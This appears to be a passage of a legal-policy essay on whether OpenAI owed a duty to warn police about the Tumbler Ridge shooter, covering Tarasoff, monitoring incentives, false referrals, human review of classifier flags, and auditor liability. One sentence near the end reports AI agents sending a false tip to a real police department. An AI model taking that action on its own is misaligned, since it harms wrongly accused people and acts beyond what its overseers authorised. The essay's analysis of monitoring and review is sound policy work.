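On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco refused to keep the attacker's chats secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) sets out OpenAI's three grounds and her answers:

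- OpenAI pointed to the RCMP's continuing investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy.
- It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody there had asserted a privacy interest, and the province itself opposed sealing.
- It cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' messages, but failed to show that the act covers ChatGPT.

Corley allowed redactions of practical guidance on making weapons. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which links to the order, reports that she also allowed redactions of references to third parties. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who called herself a minor are central to the case.

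Dupré (2026) reports in *Mass Murderer’s Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* that court filings released on 8 December made extensive logs public. The parties must still propose how to handle the complete logs. OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, so the lawsuits have already produced more of an explanation than the province could get by asking. The logs don't show who decided what inside OpenAI. Establishing that would take internal messages and testimony, which the plaintiffs can seek if the cases go ahead.

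On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases on a second ground, that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny, relaying a report by TechCrunch, says the company denied having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist". OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those refusals help OpenAI against the charge that its chatbot encouraged her, but they help less on the duty to warn, because so many refusals to one person are also a reason to review the account.

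No court has yet ruled on the negligence claims. OpenAI makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### The therapist's duty to warn

OpenAI's comparison refers to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned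 Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

American law does not generally require people to protect others from a third person's violence. An exception applies to someone who has a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the victim, and the court held that a therapist has one with a patient. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning the victim or calling the police. The court found that the campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, although they had detained Poddar and released him.

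California later narrowed the duty. *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) concerned a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood and did so after the county released him. The court found no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the threat identified no particular victim. A 1985 statute limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person.

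OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and unlike a therapist, it does not choose them, examine them or promise them treatment. But when its reviewers discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, they had one person's conversations in front of them and a standard for judging danger. In that respect, they were more like a clinician reading a file than OpenAI's argument implies.

The need for an identifiable victim may be a bigger obstacle for the plaintiffs. They allege a threat to "real people", and a court might treat the pupils of one small-town school as identifiable if the June conversations pointed to that school. If the conversations described only shootings in general, *Thompson* favours OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a case that is closer to *Tarasoff* in this respect. A user's former girlfriend is suing OpenAI, alleging that it had information about the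 danger and chose not to intervene.

The answer could be different if the cases were in Canada. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist reveal a man's plan to murder sex workers in one district of Vancouver. The court accepted that a group can be identifiable enough to justify disclosure, but left open whether the psychiatrist would have been liable for staying silent.

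### Does looking create a duty to act?

The plaintiffs could also do without the therapist. OpenAI chose to scan conversations, the argument goes, and so took on a duty to act competently on what it found. American courts recognise something like this. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly if one of three things is true:

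- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The person had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victims.
- The harm happened because somebody relied on the protection.

OpenAI's scanning fits none of these easily. The town was no worse off than if nobody had read the conversations, unless the ban made the user harder to watch. OpenAI had not taken over the police's job. Reliance is a more promising argument, since the province points to the company's statements about safety, but the plaintiffs would need to show that somebody took fewer precautions because of those statements. The legal argument that OpenAI had to act because it had read the conversations is therefore weaker than it sounds.

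The moral argument is stronger, at least when it concerns what people know. A flag alone should not create a duty to report, because at a precision of 8%, a company that had to report every flagged account would mostly report harmless users. A reasonable duty would begin when a trained reviewer concludes that a threat is credible, since that conclusion is much better evidence and calling the police takes the company little effort.

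One objection to any such duty is that it rewards companies for not checking. Early American internet law had this problem. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory publication it carried, because the company had not reviewed it. In 1995 a New York court held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post, partly because it screened its message boards. These rulings made it safer to screen nothing, and Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 partly to undo that result.

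Under US law, companies must report the child abuse material they find but have no duty to look for it. In 2023 Meta's services made more than 30 million reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, while Apple made 267. The gap isn't a measure of evasion, because Apple's services differ from Meta's and much of its traffic is encrypted. But the law does permit a company to look less and so have less to report.

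One reply is to make monitoring compulsory, so that ignorance is no defence. American banks, for example, must already watch for suspicious transactions and report them, and the law protects them from customers' lawsuits when they do. Banks and other financial businesses, such as casinos and securities firms, filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the police followed up a median of about 4% of banks' reports. The group wants lighter rules, but banks do have a clear incentive to over-report, because they can get into trouble for a missing report and rarely for a useless one. Compulsory scanning of private conversations would also be far more intrusive than watching payments, and the DSA forbids EU governments to impose a general duty to monitor.

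Another reply is to protect companies that monitor and act in good faith. The DSA does part of this, because a service doesn't lose its protection from liability for users' content merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal material. For threats, a law could protect a company that had a written standard, sent credible cases to trained reviewers and recorded their reasons, even if a reviewer's judgement turned out wrong. A company would lose the protection if it ignored its own reviewers or switched off a working monitor to avoid learning anything. This seems better than either extreme, provided the law requires the same care whether the company reports a case or decides not to.

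### Who pays for a false alarm?

A wrongly reported user has little chance of compensation in the United States. Providers that report child abuse material have immunity unless they act with malice, recklessness or intentional misconduct. California law protects people who report other crimes to the police unless they knew the report was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. A reviewer who merely misread the thriller writer's notes would be protected. Section 230 shields many good-faith decisions to restrict content, and terms of service usually let a company close accounts, although courts have had little chance to apply either to chatbots.

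Hill found a second case, in Texas, in which Google had reported a father over photos taken for a doctor and the police had cleared him. The San Francisco father considered suing but decided it wasn't worth the estimated $7,000. In 2025 the BBC reported that Meta had wrongly banned Instagram users over child sexual exploitation and restored their accounts after journalists asked about them. Users whose cases journalists didn't raise could only use the appeal form. These cases come from photo storage and social media. Comparable chatbot cases are scarce, perhaps because the services are newer or because people don't want to publicise such an accusation.

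Europeans have somewhat better prospects. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the DSA and data protection law in its treatment of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher. X had secretly limited the reach of his account after its software wrongly connected his post about child abuse legislation with abuse material. The DSA also lets users claim compensation for losses that a service causes by breaching it. That helps someone who was given no reasons for a decision or no proper way to complain, but an honest mistake made through a proper process may not be a breach.

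If companies have to pay heavily for missed threats but nothing for false alarms, they will report more people. In the earlier invented example, a looser referral standard caught five more attackers and wrongly referred 750 more users. If each missed attacker costs the company $10 million in damages, the looser standard saves it $50 million, which is more than the wrong referrals cost unless each one costs the company over about $67,000. Referring all 10,000 flagged accounts would catch the last three attackers and wrongly refer another 9,180 users. This would save the company even more than the looser standard if each wrong referral cost it less than about $3,300.

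Making companies pay damages for every honest mistake would discourage them from reporting users at all. It might be fairer for the company to cover a cleared user's legal fees and lost data up to a modest limit, without anyone having to prove carelessness, and to tell the police in writing that it had been wrong. Full damages could remain for reckless reports, such as one that left out the user's statement that the text was a novel.

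AI agents can also make reports themselves. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. If no employee chose to send a report, none can explain why it was sent, and the company that gave the agent the means to contact the police should answer for the report.

### What a human signature is worth

Human review can fail to catch a classifier's mistake. Google's reviewer looked at the father's photos and agreed with the classifier. Yet companies often offer human review as the reason to trust a serious decision.

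In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even with little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room showed that the system had ordered a valve to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and early accounts blamed the operators, who had relied on the light. A reviewer who has five minutes to judge a long conversation from only the flagged excerpt is in a similar position.

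Tumbler Ridge has so far gone differently. The plaintiffs sued the company and its chief executive, and their complaints portray the investigators as the people who got it right. But lawyers have good reason to sue whoever can pay, and managers inside a company can still blame the staff below them. Kwon told Bond that staff know they may make a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives". People who make such decisions should at least have a written standard and the full conversation. Even if Elish is right, a reviewer who had both and didn't read the conversation deserves some of the blame.

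Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and finds that most rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they do badly. People sometimes defer to a mistaken algorithm and sometimes override a correct one. The promise of oversight can then make a faulty system look acceptable and let the agency that adopted it shift responsibility to frontline staff. Green proposes that the agency justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

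Green writes about government, where an agency can often decide not to use an algorithm. An AI company that removed its reviewers would still have the flags, and would have to ignore them or let software call the police. Human review of a referral is better than either. Green's demand for evidence still applies, and a company can meet it by measuring what its reviewers change. If only 8% of a monitor's flags are correct and a reviewer confirms 95 of every 100, at least 87 of those confirmations are wrong and the review adds almost nothing. Review is useful when the reviewer dismisses most false alarms and keeps nearly all the planted threats.

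The reviewer also needs the power to act. A reviewer who can only recommend a referral should answer for the recommendation, and a manager who rejects it should answer for the rejection.

### When an auditor should share liability

An auditor who approves a bad monitor may have helped cause the resulting harm, but courts have long hesitated to make auditors pay people who did not hire them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue a company's accountants for negligence alone, because they could then owe unlimited damages to anyone who might read the accounts. The court did let the lender sue for fraud, which could include vouching for figures without any genuine basis.

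The case of the French company PIP is a closer parallel because people were physically hurt. PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the products, but that it must take all necessary steps to find out if something is wrong when it has evidence of a problem. A Paris appeal court later found TÜV negligent.

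The same distinction would suit the auditors of content monitors. An auditor who labels a proper sample, states its limits and misses a rare failure should owe an explanation and a corrected report, but no damages. An auditor should share liability after certifying a recall figure without checking unflagged traffic, or after finding banned users returning on new accounts and omitting this from the report. If the company hid the logs, it alone should pay, unless the auditor noticed the gap and signed the report anyway.

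An auditor's share of the liability should match its part in the failure. If an auditor paid for a few thousand hours' work could owe the whole cost of a mass shooting, few competent firms would take the job, and those that did would fill their reports with disclaimers. Compulsory insurance and a cap on liability for ordinary negligence would keep auditors in business. The cap should not protect an auditor who knowingly signs a false report.
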